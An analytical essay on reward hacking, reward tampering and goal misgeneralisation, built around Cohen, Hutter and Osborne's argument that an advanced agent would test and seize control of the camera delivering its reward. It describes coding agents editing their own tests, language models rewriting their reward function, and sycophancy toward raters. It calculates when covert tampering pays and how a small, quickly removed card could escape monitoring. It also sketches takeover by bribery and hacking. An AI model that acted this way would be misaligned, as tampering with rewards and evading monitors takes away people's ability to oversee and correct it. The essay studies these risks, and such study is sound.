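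*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) paraphrases a formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which a reward function is hackable if optimising it can lower the true reward. Both the upside-down block and the card over the camera fit this definition. Like the corruption function, the definition does not depend on the cause, so it cannot be used to distinguish a bad reward function from a blocked lens.

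*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares reward hacking to a company hiring lawyers to find gaps in the tax code, which leaves the code unchanged. It compares reward tampering to a company trying to influence the legal process, and so the rules themselves.

### Two tests

Two questions help to sort particular cases. The first can be called the correct-reward test. Suppose the designers had started with a reward function that gives the right reward whenever its information about the state of the world is correct, with the same cameras, wires and people supplying that information. Would the fault go away? If so, the reward was misspecified.

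The other question, the changed-link test, is whether the agent's action changed how task-relevant features of the world relate to the reward signal. If it did, and the designers did not mean to allow that change, the agent tampered. The test extends Everitt and colleagues' definition of input tampering to the whole delivery process. In their notation, the agent tampered if its action pushed $\Theta_t$ or $\Theta^R_t$ outside its intended range.

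The tests agree about the card. Cohen's digit-reading program already gives the right reward when the box is clearly visible, so it needs no correction, and the card changes how the number on the box affects the signal. The tests also agree about the Lego block, with the opposite answers, but other cases are harder to classify.

| Case | Would a correct reward function remove the fault? | Did the action change the link? |
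|---|---|---|
| A boat circles for points | Yes | No |
| A gripper hovers between camera and object | No | Depends on whether the gripper's position counts as part of the task |
| A car exploits a GPS bug | No | Yes if the car triggers the bug, no if it only drives to where the receiver is already wrong |
| A system flatters its rater | Yes if the rater simply likes flattery | Yes if flattery changes how the rater judges other answers |
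| A coding agent edits its own tests | No | Yes |

### The boat, the gripper and the GPS bug

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. The agent learned to circle in a lagoon, timing its turns to hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way down the track, but it scored 20 per cent more on average than human players.

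Krakovna and colleagues put this down to reward shaping, which means giving extra rewards along the way to make a task easier to learn. Shaping can change which policy is best unless the extra rewards are "potential-based". In that case, the designers assign a number $\Phi(s)$ to every state and pay

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for a move from $s$ to $s'$. With $\gamma = 1$, the payments around any closed loop add up to zero, so going in circles earns nothing. The lagoon paid for three targets on every lap.

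This is a misspecified reward under both tests. A reward for finishing the race quickly would have fixed the problem, and the game counted every hit correctly because the agent did not interfere with the counter.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method in which a person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A program then works out the reward function that best explains these choices, and the agent learns from that function. One robot was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it learned to hold its gripper in the camera's line of sight, which made it look to the raters as if it had a grip on the object.

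The people rating the clips meant to reward grasping, which was the right criterion, but they misjudged what had happened. A warier rater could refuse to reward any clip in which the gripper hides the object, but that rule would be about the image rather than grasping. To address the problem, OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene so that the raters could judge depth. This gave them better information without changing the criterion, which is consistent with the result of the correct-reward test.

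The changed-link test is less clear here. Nobody touched the camera, and a flat picture had never shown depth well. Everitt and colleagues count a slip of paper in front of a lens as part of $\Theta_t$, the viewing conditions, because the task has nothing to do with paper. But grasping depends on where the gripper is relative to the object. If the gripper's position is one of the task's features, the link between those features and the picture is unchanged, and the robot has merely found a position that the picture represents badly. If the only relevant feature is whether the gripper holds the object, then the gripper's position is a viewing condition and the robot did change the link. On the first reading the tests conflict, because the reward function was not at fault but the changed-link test rules out tampering.

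Everitt and colleagues give a hypothetical example of input tampering. A self-driving car discovers a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and it stops driving. The reward function is correct, since it rewards the car for being at its destination. Improving the reward function would not help while it relies on that receiver.

Whether the car tampered depends on how the bug works. If the car sends the receiver a command that overwrites the reported position, it has changed the link. But suppose the receiver always reports the destination when it is inside a certain tunnel, and the car drives there and parks. The reading is false, but the car has not changed how the receiver works, so this is not tampering by the changed-link test. The reward function also passes the correct-reward test. The designers would still have to fix the receiver or add another sensor, just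 as they would after tampering. The practical difference is that the car does not need to be able to alter the receiver, and could end up in the tunnel through trial and error.

### Flattery and edited tests

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) counts sycophancy, telling people what they want to hear, as a well-documented form of specification gaming. That is right if the rater reads and understands the whole answer and rates it highly because it is flattering. The rating then rewards the wrong thing, and using a rater who cared only about accuracy would fix the problem. If the rater does care about accuracy but can't check the facts, the case is more like the gripper.

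Flattery could also put the rater in a good mood, so that later answers get higher marks whatever their quality. The agent would then have changed the implemented reward function, which here is the rater. Everitt and colleagues treat this kind of influence as tampering, and their example is the hypothesis that social media algorithms affect their users' emotional state to get more likes. One could test for it by giving the rater the same plain answer before and after a period of flattery. A higher mark the second time would be evidence that the flattery had changed how the rater marks answers.

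Even so, serving people can't always be separated from influencing them. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a system that directs traffic and aims to satisfy its users. It can satisfy them by giving them good directions or by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach, and Krakovna and colleagues see no clear distinction between the two in such a system.

A coding agent might receive reward when its program passes a set of automatic tests. If there are too few tests, the agent might write a program that returns the expected answers for the tested inputs and fails on all others. The tests still work as written, so this is a misspecified reward. If the agent instead edits the test file so that any program passes, it has rewritten part of the implemented reward function, which Everitt and colleagues call reward-function tampering. Better tests in the same file would not help, because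 the agent could edit those too.

Not every edit to a test is tampering, though. A programmer may want the agent to correct a test written for an outdated result, even though the correction also changes which programs earn reward. Under Everitt and colleagues' definition, an edit is tampering only if it violates a condition that the designers were relying on. Someone therefore has to decide which edits the agent may make, and a careless decision is itself a specification error.

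Learning to game a reward may also make tampering more likely. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an experiment in which Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of increasingly gameable tasks. The models then rewrote their own reward function a few times, though they had not been trained to do so.

### Where different writers draw the line

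Everitt and colleagues don't count gaming a reward function as reward tampering. Later in the paper, they describe input tampering as a special kind of gaming, in which the agent exploits the reward function through false input. These statements are compatible if gaming and tampering overlap. The boat is then an example of gaming only, the car that triggers its GPS bug is an example of both, and rewriting the reward function is tampering only.

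Krakovna and colleagues use "specification gaming" more broadly. They count avoiding reward tampering among the challenges in overcoming specification gaming, along with capturing the task in a reward function and avoiding mistaken assumptions about the environment. Everitt, Krakovna and Ramana Kumar all worked on both papers, which came out within a year of each other, so the difference is probably more in vocabulary than in belief.

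Africa and Ting, in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, make wireheading a subset of reward hacking but prescribe a separate remedy for it. Ordinary reward hacking calls for a better specification, they argue, while wireheading calls for a system in which the agent cannot come to control its reward signal. They also have a formal criterion. An action $a$ is "task-focused" if it affects the observation $o$ only through the new state $s'$ that it brings about:

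$$O(o \mid s', a) = O(o \mid s').$$

Wireheading uses an action that breaks this equation.

Africa and Ting list the gripper as ordinary reward hacking. This fits their equation, because moving the gripper affects the picture only through where the gripper ends up. It fits their remedy less well, because OpenAI solved the problem by improving what the raters could see. The equation also counts covering the camera with the card as task-focused unless the modeller leaves the card out of the state, as does the ordinary Markov decision process.

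To classify every case, any of these definitions requires first deciding what belongs to the task. Engineers may find it more useful to ask what needs fixing. The boat needed a new reward, the gripper needed a better camera view, and the coding agent needs a test file that it cannot write to.

### Would a better specification help?

Cohen dislikes the term "specification gaming" because it suggests that designers could avoid the problem by specifying the reward correctly. He tells Hear This Idea that constantly showing people the boat race could give the impression that more careful thought would have been enough. In his own example, the box displays a correct number for how good the world is, and the agent intervenes where the reward takes physical form, so he finds it awkward to say that anyone misspecified the goal.

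This distinction is partly a matter of terminology. Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment as part of the specification, and they too point out that every specification has a physical form that an agent in the real world might manipulate. In their usage, the exposed camera would be a flaw in the specification. But whether any reward function could stop the agent from covering the camera is a substantive question.

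Everitt and colleagues argue that such a function often exists. Their Claim 7 is about reward functions that can use the entire history of observations and actions. If some deterministic policy reliably does the intended task, then some reward function of this kind avoids the input tampering problem. A deterministic policy always takes the same action after the same history. Call it $\pi^*$, and let the reward be

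$$R_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } A_i = \pi^*(O_1, A_1, \dots, O_i) \text{ for every } i \le t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An agent that departs from $\pi^*$ even once receives no reward from then on. Covering the camera is not part of $\pi^*$, so an agent that does it loses all later reward, even though the camera now registers a 1. In the grid with fake diamonds, the function would reward only the short route that pushes the real diamond into the goal area.

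The policy has to be deterministic so that the function can detect whether the agent has followed it. If $\pi^*$ sometimes chose randomly between two actions, either action would be consistent with it, and the function could not distinguish an agent that had chosen randomly from one that had picked the action it preferred.

So a reward function that prevents input tampering can exist, and Cohen's objection is too strong if he means that no specification could help. Claim 7 also shows a limit of the correct-reward test, which covers only functions that assign the right reward to each state of the world. The function above assigns reward based on what the agent did, regardless of how the world turned out.

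This reward function has little practical use, however, because to write it the designers would need to know the right action after every possible history. With ten possible observations at each step, there are $10^{20}$ possible sequences of observations by the twentieth step. A program could compute the right action in each case, but Everitt and colleagues observe that it would then usually be easier to run that program instead of the learning agent. The function would also give no reward to an agent that found a better method than the designers knew. Krakovna and colleagues cite move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol as a welcome surprise. Human experts had not expected the move, so a function that rewarded only the experts' own moves would have punished it.

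Designers usually want a reward function that detects when the task is complete and leaves the method to the agent. Such a function has to determine completion from observations, which the agent may be able to influence.

Even the function in Claim 7 has to run on some computer, and its output has to reach the agent. If the function gives a reward of less than 1 per step for following $\pi^*$, an agent with a long enough horizon would gain by overwriting the memory cell where the output arrives, just as it could gain by covering the camera. The original function would return 0 forever, but the agent would no longer receive its output. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that history-based rewards do not in general prevent reward-function tampering, because the old function cannot penalize the agent once a new one has replaced it.

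The designers could give the full reward of 1 for following $\pi^*$, so that the agent could gain no larger reward. The agent might still have reason to prevent anyone from ever stopping the rewards. Cohen's objection therefore holds in a narrower form. A reward function can in principle remove the incentive to fake its input, but it can't guarantee that its output reaches the agent.

### The wrong goal from the right rewards

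An agent can also go wrong when the reward function and the delivery process both work correctly. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent usually ignored it and went past the obstacles to the end. Cohen and his interviewers discuss the same kind of case with a star instead of a coin.

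In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what it was rewarded for. In one experiment, getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in every training level, and going right was apparently easier to learn. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In another experiment, agents learned to find a yellow line in a maze, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Their past rewards were consistent with pursuing either the colour or the shape.

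*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) contrasts goal misgeneralisation, where the feedback is correct but more than one goal fits it, with specification gaming, where the feedback is wrong.

The CoinRun agent had a correct reward function and did not change any link between the coin and the reward. The same is true of the car parked in the tunnel and its reward, but the cases have little else in common. The car gets more reward because of its fault, while the CoinRun agent gets less because it runs past the coin.

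*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes reward tampering as a kind of goal misgeneralisation, because the designers want the agent to learn the goals people give it and it instead learns that it could get far more reward by taking over the reward mechanism. This classification is odd, since the same paper maintains that this is the correct way for the agent to generalise from its past rewards. Everitt and colleagues instead classify their tampering problems as flaws in the training objective. The disagreement is about whether "the reward" means the number the agent should have received or whatever number it does receive. An agent that tampers has the wrong goal only under the first definition.

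Goal misgeneralisation could still lead to something very like tampering. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI system that writes changes to software and learns the goal of getting people to click "merge", the button that accepts a change. At first, the best way to get clicks is to write useful code. Later the system hacks into financial systems, steals billions of dollars and bribes people to click. Shah and colleagues consider this story quite implausible as written, but know of no concrete technical reason why such a catastrophe couldn't happen.

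Cohen thinks an agent that makes the CoinRun mistake can only be so advanced. In his version, an agent that has always found the star on the right arrives in a level where the star is on the left. It should act on whichever explanation of its past rewards it finds more plausible, and change its behaviour if no reward follows. He suspects that some of the agents in these experiments could not do this because they no longer saw their reward. This is a fair point about CoinRun, where the agents chose their actions from the pixels on the screen.

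Shah and colleagues, however, describe an agent whose observations included the reward it had just received. It had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know. In training, it often had a partner bot that visited the spheres in the correct order, and it learned to follow the bot. When the researchers substituted a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that one too, although it kept receiving negative rewards, and did far worse than it would have by acting at random.

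Seeing the reward was therefore not enough to make this agent question its partner. The partner had always been right in training, so the agent had never needed to learn when to stop following it. This does not refute Cohen, whose claim is about much more capable agents, and the agent's terrible score is the sort of handicap he predicts. But it does suggest that an agent will test explanations only if varied training teaches it to or its designers build in the habit. *CoinRun* (2023) builds it in by having the agent learn several hypotheses about its reward. Shah and colleagues suggest that a system could keep every goal that fits its training and defer to people when those goals conflict.

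An agent that tested such hypotheses would be less likely to run past the star. It would also have reason to test whether its reward depends on the number on Cohen's box or on the number the camera records.

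## Why past rewards cannot show the agent what it is rewarded for

An agent that has always received the number on Cohen's box can explain its rewards in two ways. Under the distal model, reward equals the number the box displays, and under the proximal model, it equals the number the camera records. "Distal" means far from the agent's computation, and "proximal" means close to it. Cohen borrows the words from the problem of distal content, a puzzle in philosophy about why a thought is about a distant object rather than the nearer things that carry information from it.

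An agent that takes the proximal model seriously may want to test it by interfering with the camera, which an agent that is sure of the distal model has no reason to do. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne conclude from four assumptions that a very advanced agent would run this test. Their other two assumptions concern whether the agent could then take control of its reward and whether people could stop it.

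### Why ordinary data cannot separate the two models

Suppose the box has shown 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 on three successive steps, with nothing in front of the lens. The camera recorded the same three numbers, and the agent received them as reward. Both models fit this data perfectly. A million more steps like these would not help the agent tell which model is right, because their predictions differ only when the camera records something other than the box's display.

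Bayes' rule makes this exact. If $h$ is the agent's history, then

$$\frac{P(\text{distal} \mid h)}{P(\text{proximal} \mid h)} = \frac{P(\text{distal})}{P(\text{proximal})} \times \frac{P(h \mid \text{distal})}{P(h \mid \text{proximal})}.$$

The last fraction compares how well the two models predicted the history. It equals 1 if the camera has always seen the true number, so an agent that starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the distal model still has those odds after any amount of ordinary work.

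The same limit applies to AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every environment a computer program could produce and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it doesn't take.

An interviewer on Hear This Idea asks Cohen where the reward actually comes from. Cohen answers that both models are equally correct as long as nothing interrupts the chain. He thinks earlier arguments about AI risk missed this point.

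A card in front of the camera separates them. If the box shows 0.4 and the card reads 1, the distal model predicts a reward of 0.4 and the proximal model predicts 1. The agent receives 1, so the distal model is wrong. (The agent can draw this conclusion because it put the card there itself, and it has no reason to think that a card in front of a lens changes the number on the box.)

Reward might depend on the camera, on the signal in the wire behind it, or on the value in the memory cell that the agent's algorithm reads. The table gives the reward each hypothesis predicts while the box shows 0.4.

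| Reward depends on | No interference | Card reading 1 over the camera | False 1 sent down the wire | Memory cell overwritten with 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The box | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The camera | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The wire | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| The memory cell | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *What the agent receives* | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The card test rules out only the hypothesis that reward depends on the box. Further tests would rule out the camera and then the wire, because changing any link in the chain also changes every later link but no earlier one. But the agent may not need those tests, because controlling what the camera sees brings reward under all three remaining hypotheses as long as the rest of the chain works. Cohen says only that the agent would adopt "something like" the proximal model.

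One odd reward might also be a glitch. Suppose that under the distal model there is one chance in a thousand of receiving a 1 by accident. A single card test that yields a 1 then shifts the odds from 99 to 1 against the proximal model to about 10 to 1 in its favour. A second such result raises them to about 10,000 to 1, if glitches are independent. Even an agent that initially gave the proximal model one chance in a million would favour it by about 1,000 to 1 after three such results. So the agent could learn the answer quickly, but only if it considers the question, thinks the answer is worth having and can run the test without sacrificing too much.

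### Does a capable agent ask where its reward comes from?

The first assumption is that an agent can't get beyond a certain level of competence unless it forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a human would. Cohen imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty rounds of each. To do well, it has to spend the first few rounds of each game guessing what might bring reward and testing its guesses, then use what it learns in the remaining rounds. Experience with other games helps it guess, for example, that a shiny, round, yellow object is probably a coin. It will still sometimes be unsure what it is supposed to do.

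One objection is that a program can be good at a task without modeling where its reward comes from. Randomly mutating policies and keeping the ones that score well, for example, involves no hypothesis about reward. Cohen accepts that this may be enough for narrow tasks. For tasks in which the agent has to discover the goal as it goes, he replies that the search would succeed only by finding a policy that itself reasons about where reward comes from. In a neural network, that reasoning might be implicit in the computation that produces each action.

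Two mathematical results give this reply some support. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that any agent whose regret stays below a fixed bound across a large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data. In Cohen's example, an accurate causal model would include that the box affects the reward only through the camera. However, the theorem covers only changes that the agent can cope with. An agent whose lens has always been clear could do its job well without having learned what a card over the lens would do.

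*General agents contain world models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about agents that can handle a wide range of tasks. The proof covers only environments that the agent can observe completely, which excludes an agent that sees the world through a camera. It also shows only that the policy encodes a model of the world, not that the agent uses that model to reason about its reward.

For part of 2026 there was also a practical reason to doubt the assumption. The ARC Prize foundation had released ARC-AGI-3, a test for AI systems made up of 135 handmade game-like environments. Players get no instructions and must work out both the rules and the goal. In March the leading AI systems scored below 1 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes models that beat a level but could not work out from that success which actions had been right.

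ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, gives the model scores of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects the model to the games. The model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep when it got the lower score, whereas the harness behind the higher score also preserved its reasoning between requests. GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after launch, which makes the 96 per cent figure less firm.

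These results are strong evidence that AI systems can form and test hypotheses about an unfamiliar goal. They don't show whether a system would do the same for the machinery that reports its score, since winning the games doesn't require understanding that machinery.

### When is a test worth making?

Cohen's second assumption is that a very advanced agent will plan rationally under uncertainty and recognise the value of information. He gives two extreme cases. If the agent considers one hypothesis a billion times more likely than the other and cares only about its next five rewards, it shouldn't bother testing them. It should run the test if the hypotheses are about equally plausible, testing takes little effort, and it will be acting for a long time.

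Most of the interesting cases lie in between. Suppose an agent gives the distal model a probability of 0.99 and the proximal model 0.01 (these numbers are illustrative and are not Cohen's). Honest work earns 0.6 per step, and the agent can use a single step to put up a card with a 1 on it and see what reward arrives.

If the proximal model is true, the agent receives 1 on that step and on every later one, a gain of 0.4 each time. If the distal model is true, assume that the agent receives nothing for the wasted step, so it loses 0.6 once, takes down the card and goes back to work. With $n$ steps remaining, including the test itself, and a probability $p$ for the proximal model, testing pays when

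$$0.4\,p\,n > 0.6\,(1-p), \qquad \text{or} \qquad n > \frac{1.5\,(1-p)}{p}.$$

For $p = 0.01$, the right-hand side is 148.5, so testing pays from 149 remaining steps.

| Probability of the proximal model | Remaining steps needed | Time at one step per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 149 | 2.5 minutes |
| 1 in a million | about 1.5 million | 17 days |
| 1 in a billion | about 1.5 billion | 48 years |
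| 1 in a trillion | about 1.5 trillion | 48,000 years |

For an agent that discounts its rewards and has no final step, the total weight $1/(1-\gamma)$ replaces $n$. At $p = 0.01$, the agent should test if $\gamma$ is above about 0.993.

A failed test of the proximal model reduces the agent's reward once, but a successful one increases it for as long as the agent runs. With a long horizon, the test can therefore be worthwhile even if the agent assigns the model a very low probability and has no curiosity about it.

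Not every agent reasons like this. One interviewer suggests that the second assumption may follow from the first, but Cohen disagrees because he has designed an agent that violates the second. He deliberately made that agent assume the worst, within reason, about courses of action nobody has tried. He expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that do value information, either because programmers build this in or because a search through many policies happens to find it.

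The idealised agent in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* violates the assumption in a different way. When it chooses its own actions, it plans with only the most probable model of the world. If the odds favoured the distal model 99 to 1, it would treat that model as certain and leave the camera alone, however long its horizon. It values information only when deciding whether to hand control to a human mentor. The more it expects to learn from an episode, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the actions, and a sensible mentor has no reason to cover the camera.

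This design weakens the guarantee on the agent's performance. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent eventually collects at least as much reward as its mentor. They expect it to do far better, but this is speculation. Designers who want the most reward may prefer an agent that runs its own experiments, so Cohen's prediction about ordinary progress seems reasonable, though it is a prediction about what people will build.

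### How strong would a bias against the proximal model have to be?

The third assumption is that the agent doesn't initially consider the distal model far more plausible than the proximal one. Ordinary data can't change the odds between the two models, so the initial odds stay the same as long as the agent doesn't interfere with the delivery of its observations and rewards.

Cohen grants that the assumption fails for a chess program. "I get reward when I win at chess" is a simple hypothesis. The alternative is that the agent is on a planet called Earth, where a computer simulates a chess game and sends a reward when it evaluates the game as won. All this extra detail would only explain rewards that the simple hypothesis already explains. Testing the alternative would also be awkward, because the program would have to use pawn moves to influence the people watching. A rational agent in this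 position would spend no time investigating which hypothesis is true.

A common way to quantify simplicity is to give each possible environment a prior weight of $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length in bits of its shortest description. Each extra bit halves the weight, which roughly doubles the number of steps needed before a test is worthwhile. An extra 7 bits make the proximal model about 100 times less likely than the distal one, 20 bits about a million times and 40 bits about a trillion times. For a chess program, describing the Earth and its computers would take far more than 40 bits.

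If an agent has to understand cameras and computers to do its job, both models already contain the long description. They differ only in which part of it determines the reward, and picking out the number the camera sees may take no more bits than picking out the number on the box. Cohen similarly argues that the proximal hypothesis no longer needs a much longer description once an agent has to model the world in detail anyway. Without a magic box, simplicity could even favour the proximal model, because "the number this person types" is much easier to define than "how satisfied this person is".

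The table of horizons gives a rough idea of how biased a prior would have to be for the third assumption to fail for such an agent. An agent that acts once a second and looks 48 years ahead needs a bias of about a billion to one, or 30 bits, which is less information than four characters of ordinary text. It is difficult to make even this small bias favor the right side.

A strong bias is not enough unless it favours a feature of the world outside the delivery process, such as a person's real opinion. Cohen describes an assistant that is convinced its reward consists of hearing a person say things like "perfect, that's great". The assistant can still be uncertain about which events in the world lead to its hearing those words, and one possibility is interference with the microphone.

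#### Marking some rewards as void

One of the interviewers suggests that the designers could deal with this in training by holding a sheet of paper in front of the camera a few times and telling the agent that these rewards don't count.

Cohen asks how people would tell the agent that a reward is void. Suppose they press a button that signals this to the computer. The distal model stays the same, but the proximal model becomes "reward equals the number the camera records, as long as nobody is pressing the button". This fits all the training data, including every episode with the paper. The proximal model can predict any number for the steps when the button is down, since no reward arrives to test the prediction.

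The two models still make different predictions for a card that appears when nobody presses the button, and the training included no such case. Suppose the designers added some by typing in the true number, 0.4, whenever the paper covered the display. That correction would also have to reach the agent through the delivery process, so the agent could conclude that its reward is whatever number someone types, or the camera's number if nobody types one.

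Cohen doesn't dismiss the idea completely. The extra condition makes the proximal model a little more complex, and designers might be able to add enough conditions that the agent never gives that model much weight. He would like people to find out whether this is feasible. It would probably take some ingenuity, because a single general rule, such as "the camera's number unless the designers void it", could cover many different markings while adding only as much complexity as one.

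#### A prior that makes the agent afraid to test

A stronger objection to the argument comes from Leike and Hutter, who prove that an agent can plan perfectly and still never run an experiment if it has what they call a dogmatic prior. For any computable policy $\pi$, there is a dogmatic prior that gives most of its weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows $\pi$, but gives zero reward forever after a single deviation. An agent with this prior will follow $\pi$ for as long as it expects $\pi$ to yield more than some small threshold $\varepsilon$.

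With values scaled so that full reward forever is worth 1, and $\varepsilon$ set to 0.1, the agent assigns probability $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, or about 0.91, to the punishing environment. Deviating is therefore worth at most about 0.09, even if it earns full reward in every other environment. Honest work is worth 0.6, so the agent never touches the camera.

Experience does not weaken this belief while the agent follows $\pi$, because the punishing environment makes the same predictions as the others and so its probability never changes. For the same reason, a million accurate rewards do not rule out the proximal model. The agent therefore continues to expect punishment if it tries to find out, though it has no evidence for this.

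Leike and Hutter prove that dogmatic priors exist, but their proof does not show that they are likely in practice. To build one, an engineer would need a policy $\pi$ that already does the job. Everitt and colleagues' reward function for preventing input tampering has the same problem. A more selective prior, which predicts punishment only for interfering with the delivery process, would have to identify interference in advance.

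Dogmatic priors also make agents perform badly. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, points out that such a prior can trap an agent in any loop that gives some reward, and describes a prediction task in which the agent gets only a third of the bits right, fewer than it would by guessing at random. Designers would want to fix this, usually by making the agent explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent periodically picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts as if it were true. An agent that used this method and gave the proximal model a probability of 0.01 would act on it about once in every hundred draws, covering the camera whether or not its calculations favoured a test.

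Leike and Hutter see no accepted way to choose one universal prior as the natural one, so the third assumption can't be derived from the general theory of rational agents. It has to be a claim about the particular biases that an agent gets from its designers and training.

#### A prior that charges for memory

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness* describes an attempt to build in a suitable bias. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with an operator who gives it rewards, and it is designed to maximize only the rewards it receives before the door opens. It may still be unsure whether its reward is the number the operator gives or the number the computer has stored. If nobody has tampered with the memory, both hypotheses fit its past rewards. Under the second hypothesis, the agent might try to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that later changes the stored number.

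Cohen and colleagues therefore use a prior that penalises memory. It multiplies a model's weight by a factor $\beta$, between 0 and 1, for each cell of memory the model uses during an episode. A model in which outside events affect the reward needs memory for those events, while a model that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens does not. If $\beta$ is one half, a model that needs 20 extra cells starts out about a million times less likely.

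The proof that this works rests on the Space Requirements Assumption, that every sufficiently accurate model of the dangerous kind uses more memory than the true model does. They haven't proved this assumption. As preliminary evidence, they compare ten simulated control tasks and find that the smallest successful neural networks tend to be larger when the task has more variables, from 8 units wide for a pendulum with three variables to 1,600 for a walking robot with 24. A better test would add parts to one environment and measure the extra memory required, but they knew of no such data.

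Even if the assumption is true, the method depends on the sealed room, where the agent can ignore the outside world because nothing out there affects its current rewards. An agent whose job is to improve the world has to keep track of the world, including the camera, while it works, so the proximal model needs little or no extra memory. The third assumption is therefore doubtful for chess programs and perhaps for carefully confined assistants. Nobody has yet shown how to give agents that act freely in the world a bias that would make the assumption false for them.

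### Is the test cheap?

Cohen's fourth assumption is that the agent can experiment without giving up much reward. He considers this very likely, because a highly intelligent agent can usually think of such an experiment. An agent acting in the world has far more options than a chess program, which has perhaps twenty legal moves. The assumption fails for an agent with a very short horizon, since any test takes up a large share of the time over which it maximizes reward.

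Cohen himself expects people to switch off an agent that they catch interfering with its reward. A failed test could then deprive the agent of all its future reward instead of just wasting a step, so a longer horizon no longer makes testing more attractive.

The earlier illustration can include this risk. Let $q$ be the probability that the test gets the agent shut down for good, with no reward afterwards. Over a long horizon the wasted step hardly matters, and testing pays only if

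$$(1-q)(0.6 + 0.4\,p) > 0.6.$$

At $p = 0.01$, the agent should test only if $q$ is below about 0.66 per cent, or 1 in 151. If it gives the proximal model one chance in a million, it can accept a risk of less than one in a million. If it thinks the two models are equally likely, it can accept a risk of up to 25 per cent. Good monitoring could therefore deter an agent that thinks the proximal model is very unlikely, but it works less well against one that thinks the proximal model is about as likely as the alternative.

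However, the agent can choose a test that nobody is likely to notice. If the box shows 0.60, a card that reads 0.61 distinguishes the two models as well as a card that reads 1, and the agent can remove it after one step. The agent may not even need to run a test, because glare on the lens might make the digit-reading program mistake a 3 for an 8. If the agent has other evidence of what the box displayed, that error also distinguishes the models. An agent with good general knowledge of cameras might be fairly confident which model is right before any test or accident.

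This makes the fourth assumption plausible for an agent that acts in the world over a long period, though less so where people watch closely and respond quickly. A discreet test gives the agent only a small extra reward, but the agent also learns from it that controlling the camera would bring much more.

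## How far an agent would go to secure its reward

An agent that covers its camera with a card does little harm if people notice and switch it off. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne derive a much worse outcome by adding two assumptions to the four that lead the agent to run its test. These two are more controversial and have less argument supporting them.

The fifth assumption is that an agent with a rich enough set of actions could probably take lasting control of its delivery process against anyone who might interfere, which Cohen calls taking over the world. The sixth is that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat a less capable one in any winnable game. Here, the game is for control of the camera and the resources that could protect it.

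The sixth assumption "seems pretty clear to me", Cohen said on the podcast Hear This Idea. It nearly follows from the meaning of "more capable", but it doesn't specify how much more capable an agent must be to win against people, who start with control of the power stations, the computers and the off switch.

The fifth assumption is harder to support and remains mostly an assertion. When an interviewer remarks that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed, Cohen agrees that it is hard. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* sketches a route in which an AI system gathers skills and resources, gains influence through persuasion, bribery and hacking, and then disempowers humanity, perhaps with engineered bioweapons. It adds that nobody can predict the details, just as nobody can predict the moves with which a superhuman chess program will win. But people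 are confident that the chess program will win because such programs have won many games, and there is no comparable record for taking over the world.

### Why the card alone is a bad plan

The earlier comparison, in which one unpaid step spent putting up a card brought the agent 1 per step instead of 0.6, assumed that nobody reacted to the card. Suppose instead that after each step with the card in place, people stop the agent with probability one half, and it receives nothing from then on. Over ten steps it expects

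$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{256} \approx 1.996,$$

against 6 for honest work. A longer horizon doesn't help, because the sum never exceeds 2. If the chance of being stopped is $d$ per step, the total never exceeds $1/d$.

| Chance per step that people stop the agent | Horizon 3 | Horizon 10 | Horizon 100 | Horizon 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 9 | 99 | 999 |
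| 1 in 100 | 2.0 | 8.6 | 63 | 100 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.9 | 6.1 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 in 2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2 | 2 |
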